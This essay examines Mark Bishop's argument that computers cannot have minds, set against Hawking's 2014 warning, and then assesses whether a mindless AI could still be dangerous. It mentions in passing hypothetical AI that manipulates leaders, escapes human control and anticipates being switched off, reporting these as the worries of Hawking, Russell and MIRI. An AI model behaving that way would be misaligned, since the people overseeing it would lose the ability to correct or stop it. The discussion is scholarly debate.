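# Mark Bishop's "artificial stupidity" reply to warnings about superintelligent AI

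## Hawking's warning and Bishop's answer

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that artificial intelligence could end the human race. J. Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, replied in New Scientist within the month. He wrote that computers will never have understanding, consciousness or mathematical insight, and so will not overtake us. He worried instead about badly designed machines with too much power, above all weapons that fire without a human decision. He used the term "artificial stupidity" for the harm such machines do when they act without understanding what they are doing.

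Hawking and Bishop both thought that AI could endanger humanity. They disagreed about how, and their disagreement stemmed from an older philosophical dispute over whether a computer can have a mind.

### The warning

Hawking had the motor neurone disease ALS and spoke through a computer. Intel had built him a new system, and engineers from the British company SwiftKey had contributed software that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he gave his warning in reply to a question about this system. Bishop's later book chapter, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, says the interviewer, Rory Cellan-Jones, asked more broadly how far engineers had come towards creating AI. Hawking granted that the primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, and then said, "The development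 of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

Hawking argued that a machine as intelligent as its makers could redesign itself, and would do so at an ever-increasing rate. Because humans change only as fast as biological evolution allows, he said, they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

Hawking had helped make the fuller case seven months earlier. In May 2014 he, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for the Independent, prompted by a Hollywood film. They argued that machines could surpass human intelligence because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They also drew on the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 idea that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly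 improve its own design. This runaway process, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster, is usually called an intelligence explosion. The writer Vernor Vinge spoke of a "singularity", and Bishop uses the same word for the result.

Such a process ends in a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) quotes a very similar definition from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also quotes Good's remark that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

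The fear comes from that proviso. Hawking and colleagues imagined a machine that outsmarts financial markets, manipulates human leaders and develops weapons nobody can understand. They wrote that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They thought humanity was responding roughly as if an alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades and we had replied only that we would leave the lights on. Their main complaint was that people were neglecting the problem, with little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes.

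The Independent article gives no date for the arrival of superhuman machines, but Hawking gave a rough one the next year. He told a London conference that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years and that their goals would have to be aligned with ours by then, as BioEdge's *Brace yourself, humanity!* (2015) reported. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also took Hawking's side, though in milder terms. Asked on Reddit how great a threat machine superintelligence would be, he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned", according to TechRadar's *Scared of robots*.

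Many of the experts who disagreed with Hawking disputed the timing or the evidence. Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, collected reactions for the news agency AFP four days after the interview. Tony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime. Allan Tucker of Brunel University pointed out that humans still directed even the most agile robots of the day, and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, objected that Hawking had no data to support his view. Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that full AI would come within a few decades and that he was betting it would be a good thing.

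None of this fully answers the warning. Müller argues that if the possible loss is human extinction, even a small probability is reason enough to study the danger, just as a 3% chance of a crash would be reason enough to get off a plane. Saying that the danger is decades away doesn't answer this argument, but showing that it will never arise would, and that is the claim Bishop set out to defend.

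### Bishop and Warwick

Bishop came to the question as an AI engineer. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, *Plain Talk About Talking AI with J Mark Bishop*, he dates his doctorate to 1989. It covered neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and swarm intelligence, in which many simple agents solve a problem together. He started out believing that AI would be "great in all circumstances" and that engineers would want to build a machine that acts like a human. He has been a sceptic since reading the American philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a computer could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it. In 2002 Bishop and the philosopher John Preston published a volume of essays on Searle's argument by ten cognitive and AI scientists and ten philosophers. A significant number of the contributors,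 perhaps half, doubted that Searle had succeeded, but Bishop was still convinced by the argument when he finished the project.

He still kept building AI systems. ICRAC's biographical page *Mark Bishop* lists face recognition for BT, forecasting for the National Grid, and software that the UK's National Audit Office used to find possible savings of over £500 million a year in health service purchasing. From 2010 to 2014 he chaired the AISB, the UK's society for artificial intelligence. He calls this one of the great ironies of his career, because by then he was a well-known critic of what AI can achieve.

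During those years the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns to control "killer robots", co-opted him onto its organising committee. Goldsmiths' *Killer Robots* records that he argued in New Scientist in 2013 that a ban on such weapons was essential. He also took part in United Nations sessions on them in Geneva in 2014 and 2015. His concern about weapons is therefore older than his quarrel with Hawking.

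The quarrel predated Hawking's warning. Before Goldsmiths, Bishop had worked under Kevin Warwick in the cybernetics department at the University of Reading. In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, Warwick observed that robots with the brain power of an insect already existed. He predicted that robots with the brain power of a cat would come soon, followed by machines as intelligent as humans, which would usurp and subjugate us. Bishop saw Hawking's warning as the same prediction from someone more famous, and wrote, "I did not agree then, and do not now."

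Bishop disagrees partly with how Warwick extrapolates. In the chapter he borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison that a monkey climbing a tree gets slightly closer to the moon but can never reach it that way. Müller thinks Dreyfus has a point, but also cites Bostrom's reply that past overprediction does not show AI to be impossible. Bostrom seems right. The monkey comparison persuades only someone who already knows that trees do not reach the moon. Bishop knew that he needed a separate argument to show that computers cannot reach minds.

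### The reply, step by step

Bishop's reply depends on two terms, strong AI and computationalism. Strong AI is Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, rather than merely simulating one. Computationalism is the view that thinking, or having a mind, consists in carrying out the right computation. If it is true, giving a computer a mind requires only the right program. Searle contrasted strong AI with "weak AI", which uses the computer as a powerful tool and aims only to simulate intelligent behaviour. Bishop does not object to weak AI and has spent much of his career producing it.

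Bishop's *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014) is a short magazine piece. Laid out in order, its argument goes like this:

1. An intelligence explosion needs strong AI. Warwick's prediction, and Hawking's after it, assume that a program will one day reproduce every aspect of the human mind. Bishop accepts that if this were possible a runaway would eventually follow, because AI systems would design better AI systems while raw computing power kept doubling every two years.
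2. Strong AI is impossible. Bishop gives three arguments: Searle's, that computers lack understanding; his own, which he calls Dancing with Pixies, that they lack consciousness; and one from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, that they lack mathematical insight.
3. Computers will therefore never replicate all the faculties of the human mind, and they will not supersede us.
4. Machines that fall short of us can still threaten humanity. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, could turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe when poorly designed systems confront each other.

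Bishop says Hawking is both wrong and right, and compares him to Schrödinger's cat, which is both dead and alive in the physicists' thought experiment. He thinks Hawking is wrong to expect machines to surpass human intelligence, but right that they may threaten our future. Bishop ends the essay by saying that one can accept that AI threatens humanity's survival without believing it will ever become more intelligent than we are.

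Bishop denies that AI will bring disaster through superintelligence, but he still considers it dangerous. In the chapter version of his argument, he writes that current AI systems already pose a real "existential threat" and that "we should be very concerned". This conflicts with Müller's summary when introducing the chapter, which reports Bishop as arguing that there is no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI.

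The two halves of Bishop's reply also depend on each other less than they appear to in the essay. The worry about weapons requires only that present-day machines judge badly, and Bishop says he is worried "precisely because current AI is not akin to human intelligence". Even if all three arguments against machine minds were mistaken, the case against handing weapons to today's software would be almost as strong. He and Hawking hardly disagreed on this point. The Independent article of May 2014 had already described weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets as a near-term danger, and had noted the calls for a treaty to ban them.

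The first half is weaker. In New Scientist, Bishop concludes from the three arguments that "some broader aspects of human mentality" will always elude computers. This does not show that computers cannot supersede us, since a machine might lack something we have and still outdo us at whatever determines who is in charge. The chapter partly addresses this problem by proposing a "humanity gap", a permanent difference between a human mind and any computation. Bishop infers from it that a person working alongside a future AI will always be more powerful than that AI on its own. This claim is bolder than anything in the magazine piece, and experience could count against it.

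Step 1 is also open to challenge, because strong AI is a claim about having a mind, whereas superintelligence is defined by performance. Hawking and his co-authors wrote about what machines might do and never mentioned consciousness. Müller observes that Bostrom's book deals with consciousness in a footnote.

### Later versions

ICRAC describes the New Scientist piece as the most downloaded article of its issue and counts 39 appearances of Bishop's work in the national and international media from 2013 on, most notably against the predictions of Hawking and Gates. Bishop published another short essay in the online magazine Scientia Salon in March 2015. He extended it into the chapter, which is the twelfth and last in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), edited by Müller for CRC Press. Besides discussing the humanity gap, Bishop proposes in the chapter that meaning and creativity are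 grounded in the body and in society, and he presents a more cheerful view of AI that keeps "humans in the loop".

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021), published in Frontiers in Psychology, moved Hawking's words to a footnote. Bishop focused instead on everyday failures of commercial AI, such as self-driving cars that crash and chatbots that turn racist. The computer scientist Judea Pearl blamed such errors on systems that only fit curves to data, and wanted machines that reason about causes. Bishop replied that this would not help, because a computer cannot understand anything. He also quoted the Google engineer François Chollet, who said in 2017 that if AI were going to undergo runaway self-improvement, it would already be happening. Unlike the three philosophical arguments, this observation about the technology of 2017 can go out of date.

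Soon after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became popular, Bishop told the podcast Pondering AI that some of what such systems do was "literally astonishing", and singled out their ability to write working programs from a plain description. He admitted that it was not at all obvious to him why a machine that merely continues a text could do this. He still held that these systems understand nothing and go wrong in ways no human would. But he also called it a matter of deep philosophical interest how much human knowledge a machine can replicate without understanding. That is awkward for his case against Hawking, which starts from the premise that runaway AI requires a real mind.

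## Three arguments that computers cannot have minds

Bishop's claim that strong AI is impossible rests on three arguments that predate his dispute with Hawking. Searle published the argument about understanding in 1980, Penrose popularised the argument about mathematics from 1989 on, and Bishop published his own argument, about consciousness, in 2002. None of them depends on how capable computers currently are. Bishop presents them as a priori arguments that apply to every possible program, including neural networks and Pearl's causal models.

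### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s the AI laboratory at Yale invited Searle to speak. Researchers there were writing programs that answered questions about very short stories, such as why Jack went up the hill (to fetch a pail of water), and they claimed that the programs understood the stories. Bishop reports that Searle was so astonished by this claim that he had worked out a thought experiment against it before he arrived.

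Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three piles of paper covered in Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese and does not even recognise the marks as writing. A rule book in English tells him how to match marks in one pile with marks in another, purely by their shapes, and which marks to hand back. The people outside call the first pile a script, the second a story and the third questions about the story. They call the rule book the program and the marks he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, and he understands both the stories and the questions.

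The room is meant to establish the first premise of a short argument:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics: handling symbols by their shapes does not supply their meaning.
2. Programs are formal: they specify only what to do with symbols of given shapes.
3. Minds have content: thoughts are about something.
4. Therefore programs are not minds, and computationalism is false.

Searle's Chinese room argument applies to more than the simple programs of the 1970s. Bishop points out in *Dancing with Pixies* (2002) that the rule book could also specify how a neural network learns or how a humanoid robot moves. He also stresses that Searle never denied that a machine could think, only that carrying out the right computation is enough to make it think.

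The best-known objection, the "systems reply", came from Berkeley. Its defenders grant that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but say that he is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the papers, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers made the objection more exact. He sees two separate causal structures in the room, one in the man's brain and one among the marks on paper. Because a single computer can run two programs at once, he thinks we should expect two minds in the room. On his view, the man's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about whether the other mind understands it.

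Bishop answers with an example in which Searle receives the same joke in Chinese and in English. When someone passes the Chinese version into the room, Searle follows the rules and hands back the characters for "ha ha", without finding anything funny or knowing that it was a joke. When someone passes in the English version, he laughs. In Pondering AI, Bishop gives a similar example from home, where his nine-year-old daughter laughs along at adult jokes that he knows she doesn't get. He concludes that the right response doesn't prove understanding, and that the Chinese and English cases differ in kind because only the English one comes with the experience of finding something funny.

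I doubt this example would persuade a defender of the systems reply, who already agrees that the man doesn't get the Chinese joke. The question was whether anything else in the room gets it, and the example assumes that nothing does. It does make clear what Bishop means by understanding. He thinks understanding often has a felt component, though he concedes that not everyone accepts this. In his other example, he scored ten out of ten in school mathematics by applying a formula for integration, and only later had the "Eureka moment" of seeing why it worked. But a pupil who sees why a method works can usually also do more with it, such as adapt it to an unfamiliar problem, and a computationalist will say that this ability is the understanding. If the feeling is what matters, the Chinese room argument needs a separate argument that computers feel nothing.

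### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop argues that running a program does not produce phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, such as pain or the look of red. He was responding to Warwick, who liked to say that his small learning robots were "as conscious as a slug" because their networks had about as many artificial neurons as a slug's brain has real ones. Bishop found such remarks bizarre and set out to show what they imply. His argument is a reductio ad absurdum. If running a program produced experience, every rock would have experience too, which is absurd.

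Bishop devotes most of the argument to the claim about rocks. He starts from a toy machine that Alan Turing described in 1950. A wheel cycles through three positions, Q1, Q2 and Q3, moving one place at each tick of a clock. The machine's only input is a lever that works a brake, which holds the wheel in place while it is on. Suppose that the wheel starts at Q1, and that the brake is on for the first tick and off afterwards. An ordinary counter, like a car's milometer, stands next to the machine and goes up by one at each tick.

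| Counter reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the wheel | Q1 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q1 | Q2 |
| Brake at the next tick | on | off | off | off | off | – |

If the readings 0, 1 and 4 count as Q1, 2 and 5 count as Q2, and 3 counts as Q3, the counter goes through exactly the same sequence of states as Turing's machine.

The mapping works only because we know the input. If the brake could be on or off at any tick, five ticks would allow 32 different runs, and for a complex machine the number of possible runs soon exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe. No simple counter could match them all. Fixing the input leaves a single run, which is just a list of states. Bishop suggests that one could record everything a robot's sensors deliver, so that its input is also known. Every real computer has finite storage, so its run on that input is also a list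 of states, though a much longer one.

The step from the counter to the rock comes from Hilary Putnam, who first developed functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because signals from natural clocks, such as light and gravity, constantly reach it. A rock therefore goes through a series of distinct states, which can replace the counter's readings. Putnam concluded that every such object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Bishop claims only that over a limited time any open physical system goes through the same run as a given program on a given input. If a robot felt something during that time purely because it ran its program, then the rock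 and everything else felt it too, a result Bishop describes as finding "little pixies dancing everywhere".

One objection is that nobody can write such a mapping until the run is over. In 1981, Douglas Hofstadter dismissed mappings of this type as "not science". Bishop replies that engineers also choose which voltage counts as "true", and that anyone can repeat the run with the same input once the mapping exists. I think this reply is fair, but it leaves open the more serious question of whether going through a list of states amounts to running a program at all.

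### What the machine would have done

Chalmers argued against Putnam in 1996 that going through the right sequence of states is not enough to implement a program. The system must also be such that it would respond correctly to inputs it never receives. If the brake had been on at the third tick, Turing's wheel would have stayed put, but the counter would have moved on. Chalmers wrote that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the right sequence of states without being a cognitive system.

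The state of a computer or a brain has many components that affect one another, and Chalmers added the requirement that a genuine implementation have a separate physical part for each. An arbitrary object could meet this requirement by brute force only if every part held a record of everything that had happened in all the others. A system with three parts would then grow about 5 × 10^47 times larger within 100 steps. So rocks do not implement minds, and Chalmers considers computationalism safe. He allowed, however, that one system can implement several automata at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that the same system would then have different minds, and that such cases undermine the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind.

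In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied directly to Chalmers. He considers a robot, R1, that meets all of Chalmers's conditions and has a red square in view throughout. Much of its program deals with inputs that never arrive. Bishop imagines deleting these unused branches one at a time until the result is R2, a robot that can go through only one sequence of states. All the robots in the series go through the same states and report the same red square. If R1 has a bright experience of red and R2 has none, the experience must fade or disappear somewhere in the series. But each step removes only code that was not running. Bishop finds it incredible that this could affect what the robot feels, so he concludes that R1 and R2 must feel the same. He borrowed the design from Chalmers, who had used a similar series to argue that an exact simulation of a brain would be conscious.

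When they discussed it, Chalmers objected that R1 is sensitive to its input and R2 is not. Bishop replied that a camera fault could leave R1's image store showing a red square whatever is in front of it. R1 would then be as insensitive to the world as R2, but its program would be unchanged and would read the same numbers as before, so its experience should also be unchanged, like a hallucination of red.

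I don't think this answer works, because the damaged R1 would still react differently if the contents of its image store changed, and R2 would not. Chalmers had already covered nearly the same case in his 1996 paper, which discusses people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. Their brains are still sensitive to input, since they would respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex.

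The deletion series is harder to answer. A computationalist can insist that the capacity to respond differently is a real physical feature of R1, but must then accept that removing idle circuitry can dim an experience. Ron Chrisley's 2006 talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* describes Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation is defined with weak causal requirements or none, whether something computes depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. If the requirements are strong, which Chrisley considers much more plausible, what the machine would have done has to matter. Chalmers noted in 1996 that Tim Maudlin had raised a similar puzzle, but left it for another occasion. His web page *Responses to articles on my work* lists both of Bishop's 2002 papers among those he "may or may not respond to".

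One can also accept Bishop's series without accepting his conclusion about rocks. Even if R2 is clockwork, it could have many parts that act on one another during the run, unlike a counter or a rock matched to the run by a written list. To extend the argument from R2 to the rock, Bishop must also assume that only the sequence of overall states matters.

Another critic, Peter Fletcher of Keele University, objected that a system recognises a sentence only if it would have treated other sentences differently. Bishop answered that recognising a sentence is distinct from having an experience, and that recognition may or may not require the ability to respond to other inputs. So even if Dancing with Pixies shows that computers do not feel, it doesn't show that they can't understand language, unless understanding has to be felt.

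### Accepting the pixies

Bishop's reductio fails to persuade people who do not find its conclusion absurd. That conclusion is panpsychism, the view that mind or experience is present throughout the physical world. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, treats consciousness as intrinsic to computation and all physical processes as computations, and accepts that this is a kind of panpsychism. Bishop told Pondering AI that he has met people who are "completely sanguine" about the idea. One blogger took him for a panpsychist until Bishop explained in the comments that he meant the conclusion to be absurd (SelfAwarePatterns, *Panpsychism and definitions of "consciousness"*, 2016).

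Bishop's case against panpsychism is brief. In his book chapter he appeals to our scientific knowledge of the physical world and the wish to explain everything in physical terms, which will not trouble a panpsychist who accepts all of physics. His better point is that his argument leads to a much more extreme view than ordinary panpsychism. According to Turausky, in *Contemporary Panpsychism*, present-day panpsychists attribute only bare subjective experience to everything, without emotion, belief or even awareness as humans know it. If Bishop is right about the mapping, every object has every possible sensation, and computation cannot explain why a particular brain has the experiences it has and not others. Someone could believe that electrons have some faint experience and still refuse to believe that a teacup is in agony, in love and seeing red all at once. So I think a panpsychist has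 almost as much reason as anyone else to look for a fault in the mapping, and the argument depends on the dispute over what a machine would have done.

### Mathematical insight

The third argument starts from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, some arithmetical statement is true but not provable from that set. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true and so is not a machine following those rules. Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

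Bishop uses a version from the later book about computations that never stop. An example is the instruction to find an odd number that is the sum of n even numbers. A computer would search forever, and we know this because sums of even numbers are always even. Suppose that A is a procedure containing every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation will never stop. List all computations that take a single number as C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on. Given the numbers p and n, A looks for proof that C_p(n) never stops, and A itself stops only if it finds one. The argument then runs:

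1. If A(p, n) stops, then C_p(n) does not stop.
2. Let p and n be the same number. If A(n, n) stops, then C_n(n) does not stop.
3. A(n, n) now depends on one number only, so it must be somewhere in the list. Call its place k, so that A(n, n) = C_k(n).
4. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) = C_k(k).
5. By step 2, if A(k, k) stops, then C_k(k) does not stop.
6. But these are the same computation, so if C_k(k) stops, it does not stop. Hence it does not stop.
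7. A(k, k) does not stop either, so A never establishes the fact we have just established.
8. We therefore know something that A cannot find out, and A does not contain all of human mathematical understanding.

The derivation is valid, but step 1 assumes that A is sound, meaning that A never classifies a computation as endless when it would stop. If A contained a single mistake, C_k(k) might stop after all. So we have proved only that if A is sound, then C_k(k) never stops. A machine can prove this too, since each step is ordinary logic. To get further than the machine, we would have to know that A is sound. But A is supposed to contain every method that mathematicians have, and nobody has written it down, let alone checked it. Mathematicians have also been wrong about much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege thought he had secure foundations for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction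 in them in 1902.

Penrose replies that mathematicians' methods should all be knowable, and that if one of them were wrong, someone would eventually discover the error. Mathematicians plausibly do correct their mistakes as a community, but a machine could do that too, and neither would be sound at every moment. In response to the suggestion that mathematicians might blindly follow a rule book too complicated to understand, like Searle in his room, Penrose asks how such a rule book could have arisen, whether by natural selection or by some form of engineering or learning. Bishop does not take up this question.

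Penrose's own conclusion, which he labels G, is more cautious than step 8. Bishop prints it as "Human mathematicians are not using a knowably sound argument to ascertain mathematical truth". The word "argument" is almost certainly a slip for "algorithm", because the derivation is about algorithms and a mathematical proof is itself a knowably sound argument. Bishop also places the sentence in the 1994 book but gives a page reference to the 1989 one. With "algorithm" restored, G still allows that mathematicians follow a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound, or one that is mostly reliable but sometimes wrong. Penrose was struck that none of the commentators in a 1995 symposium on his book disputed G, but because G allows these possibilities, they could accept it and still believe that the mind is a computer.

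Bishop doesn't defend the argument from Gödel's theorem in detail. He quotes the philosopher John Burgess, who remarked that the thesis may be fallacious but that logicians do not all agree where the fallacy lies. That is poor support for so large a claim, and I think this is the weakest of the three arguments. In his chapter, Bishop also extends the argument from mathematical to "creative" insight, but Gödel's theorem has no bearing on creative insight.

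### A living body in a world

Bishop told Pondering AI that his talks on these arguments provoke heated reactions nine times out of ten. He thinks this is because people often assume that anyone who rejects computationalism must believe in something supernatural. He considers people who hope to upload their minds to be the dualists, because they treat the mind as separable from the body. In the 1960s, he says, there was hardly any scientific alternative to computationalism, but now there are several. They include the embodied approach of Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, the ecological psychology of James Gibson, and enactive theories, which explain the mind through a creature's active interaction with its surroundings.

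Bishop proposes that meaning is grounded in the body and in society, but he says that giving a computer wheels and a camera doesn't help it acquire meaning. His reason is that the AI in such a "tin can robot" is simply bolted on, and it hardly matters what the body is made of.

With his colleague Slawomir Nasuto, Bishop tested the idea on two other cases. Animats are robots controlled by cultures of real neurons. "Zombie" animals have living bodies whose movements an experimenter controls from outside, for example by using light to stimulate selected nerve cells. Both have living tissue and a connection between sensing and moving, but Bishop and Nasuto deny that this connection gives rise to meaning in either case. In an ordinary animal, the body's needs drive behaviour, so an animal that runs low on energy looks for food. In these two cases the direction is reversed, because the experimenter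 imposes behaviour unrelated to the cells' needs and the cells then have to supply the energy for it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently defended a related position. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, and Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that an essay by Seth on the subject won the 2025 Berggruen prize. Bishop's positive view still needs support of its own. The three arguments, if they worked, would show that computation alone does not make a mind. They would not show that metabolism does, or rule out an artificial system that had whatever else is required. The chapter is therefore more guarded than the magazine article. In it, Bishop suggests "a note of caution" before calling any artificial system a mind in its own right until someone has met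 the three challenges and taken embodiment more seriously.

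## Whether a dangerous AI would need a mind

Even if Bishop is right that no computer will ever have a mind, he still has to show that mindless machines could not take over. He argues first that a machine that understands nothing will always be weaker than a person working with the same machine. He also argues that a machine wants nothing, so it would subjugate us only if an engineer programmed it to.

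### Ability without understanding

In his 2021 paper, Bishop asks why seventy years of AI research have produced machines that drive cars and beat the best Go players, but almost no progress on machines that apply knowledge from one domain in another. He thinks machines will never do this because it takes genuine understanding. He describes an "unbridgeable gap" between the problem-solving that engineers build into a machine and people's general problem-solving. This is the humanity gap again, and he predicts that it will persist however good computers become at chess, driving or weather forecasting.

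Bishop has some evidence that AI systems are limited. He told Pondering AI that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected image classifiers to replace radiologists, but that a classifier that worked in one hospital often failed in another. The 2021 paper mentions the chatbot XiaoIce, whose conversations had averaged no more than 23 turns for several years. But these examples only concern particular systems that existed at the time. A limit on every future machine would have to come from Bishop's three philosophical arguments, and two of them don't establish one.

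The Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the machine's outward performance is perfect. Bishop writes that Searle, following his rule book, has in effect passed an unconstrained Turing test, in which the questioner may ask anything. Suppose someone asks, in Chinese, how an engineer's knowledge of vibrating bridges might help a drum maker. If the answer is as good as a native speaker's, the room has applied knowledge from one domain to another, although Searle understood nothing. Bishop could reply that Searle only supposed that such a rule book exists, and that nobody will ever write one. He may be right, but the thought experiment gives no reason to believe that writing one is impossible.

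Dancing with Pixies concerns only experience. The robots in Bishop's series all report the same red square, whether or not they feel anything. To derive a limit on ability, he would have to add that feeling contributes something to human thought that no unfeeling process could. He says that sensation grounds both meaning and desire, but he doesn't show that behaviour would suffer without it.

Only the argument from Gödel's theorem implies that there is something machines cannot do. If Penrose is right, then for any sound machine there is a computation that people can prove never ends but the machine cannot. A person working with the machine could add this fact to its results, so together they could prove more than the machine alone. This is the most exact form of the humanity gap, but it guarantees an advantage of only one statement, about a computation built from the machine's own program.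 People could keep that advantage and still lose to the machine in financial markets or weapons design, two of the fields that worried Hawking and his co-authors. Penrose also claims, more broadly, that conscious thinking has an ingredient no computation can supply. If so, mathematicians should keep an advantage in ordinary mathematics as well.

Even a real human advantage would not ensure that the team wins, because a person improves a machine's results only by knowing when to overrule it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The combination helped where the people alone were better than the AI and hurt where the AI alone was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and better ways of working together might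 change the result. But the human contribution shrank as the machine's relative ability grew, which is the opposite of what Bishop's argument needs.

His prediction also assumes that the AI on the human side does what people ask. A person working with a future AI might well defeat the same AI acting alone if the person's copy is reliable. Hawking and his co-authors doubted this when they asked whether anyone could control such systems at all.

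### Competence and malice

The usual reply to Bishop is that the danger depends on what a machine can do, whether or not it has a mind. Bostrom takes this position in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the relevant passages in its response to critics, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote he also declines to assume that the machine's states are really about anything. He thinks Searle is wrong on that point, but considers it irrelevant to the book's concerns. Bishop's three arguments could therefore all succeed without contradicting Bostrom's account of the danger.

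Chalmers separates the two questions in the same way when he argues that an intelligence explosion is possible. He measures intelligence by outputs alone, and observes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He then shows that the argument can do without the word "intelligence" altogether. It needs three assumptions:

1. There is some capacity G, such as skill at programming, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G.
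2. People can build a system that has more G than they do.
3. Some other capacity that we care about, such as a form of reasoning, rises when G rises enough.

If all three hold and nothing interferes, both capacities grow explosively. But the gains could still shrink with each generation. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation and then to 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, the total would never get much beyond 21%. Whether real gains shrink like this is an engineering question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the machines feel anything. This undercuts the first step of Bishop's reply to Hawking, which is that a runaway requires strong AI.

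Searle had reviewed Bostrom's book in the New York Review of Books two months before Hawking's interview, and he argued much as Bishop would. According to *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014), Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He conceded that a computer can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious. But he argued that for a superintelligence to destroy us maliciously, its malice would have to be real, which requires consciousness.

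Hibbard answered that the danger lies in the machine's behaviour, and that many of the risks involve no malice. MIRI gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code in its trading algorithms. It also compared a future AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. Searle concedes that an unconscious machine can win at chess, so he needs some reason why it could not also win a contest for money or territory. He may be right that the machine would intend nothing and deserve no blame, but that would not reduce the harm to those who lost.

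Russell, who had written the Independent article with Hawking, answered such critics in a passage that MIRI quotes. He says that his main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* applies this to the idea that we could just switch off a dangerous machine. It compares this to hoping to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares, because a sufficiently capable opponent would have anticipated the move.

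Bishop's one way to resist is to argue that a machine would need something like consciousness to plan as well as we do. MIRI admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. If it were true, Bishop's arguments against machine consciousness would also limit what machines can do. But he would need evidence about how consciousness contributes to planning, and none of his three arguments provides it.

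### Where a machine's goals come from

Bishop has another reason to doubt that machines will take over, and it would apply even if they became extremely capable. In his chapter, he describes any apparent goal in a robot as at best a reflection of its designer's wishes. He asks on what basis a robot would set out to subjugate mankind unless its engineer had explicitly programmed it to.

He illustrated the point on Pondering AI with a six-legged robot from his time at Reading. A fellow student controlled it with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidate solutions and keeps those that score best on a fitness function. The robot waddled for half an hour without getting anywhere, but eventually it walked. The student said it had learned to walk for itself. Bishop was impressed until he read the fitness function, which gave a high score for walking across the floor.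 Random changes were bound to produce a successful sequence of leg movements sooner or later. He concluded that the robot had not decided to walk and had no more choice than a clockwork mechanism.

Bishop is right about the robot, but the story also shows how little its designer had to specify. The student chose a score, and the algorithm found leg movements that nobody had written down. If he had accidentally rewarded leg movement instead of distance, the same process might have perfected the waddle just as inevitably, and with no more desire. So even if every machine goal comes from an engineer, the engineer may not have intended, or even foreseen, what the machine does to pursue it.

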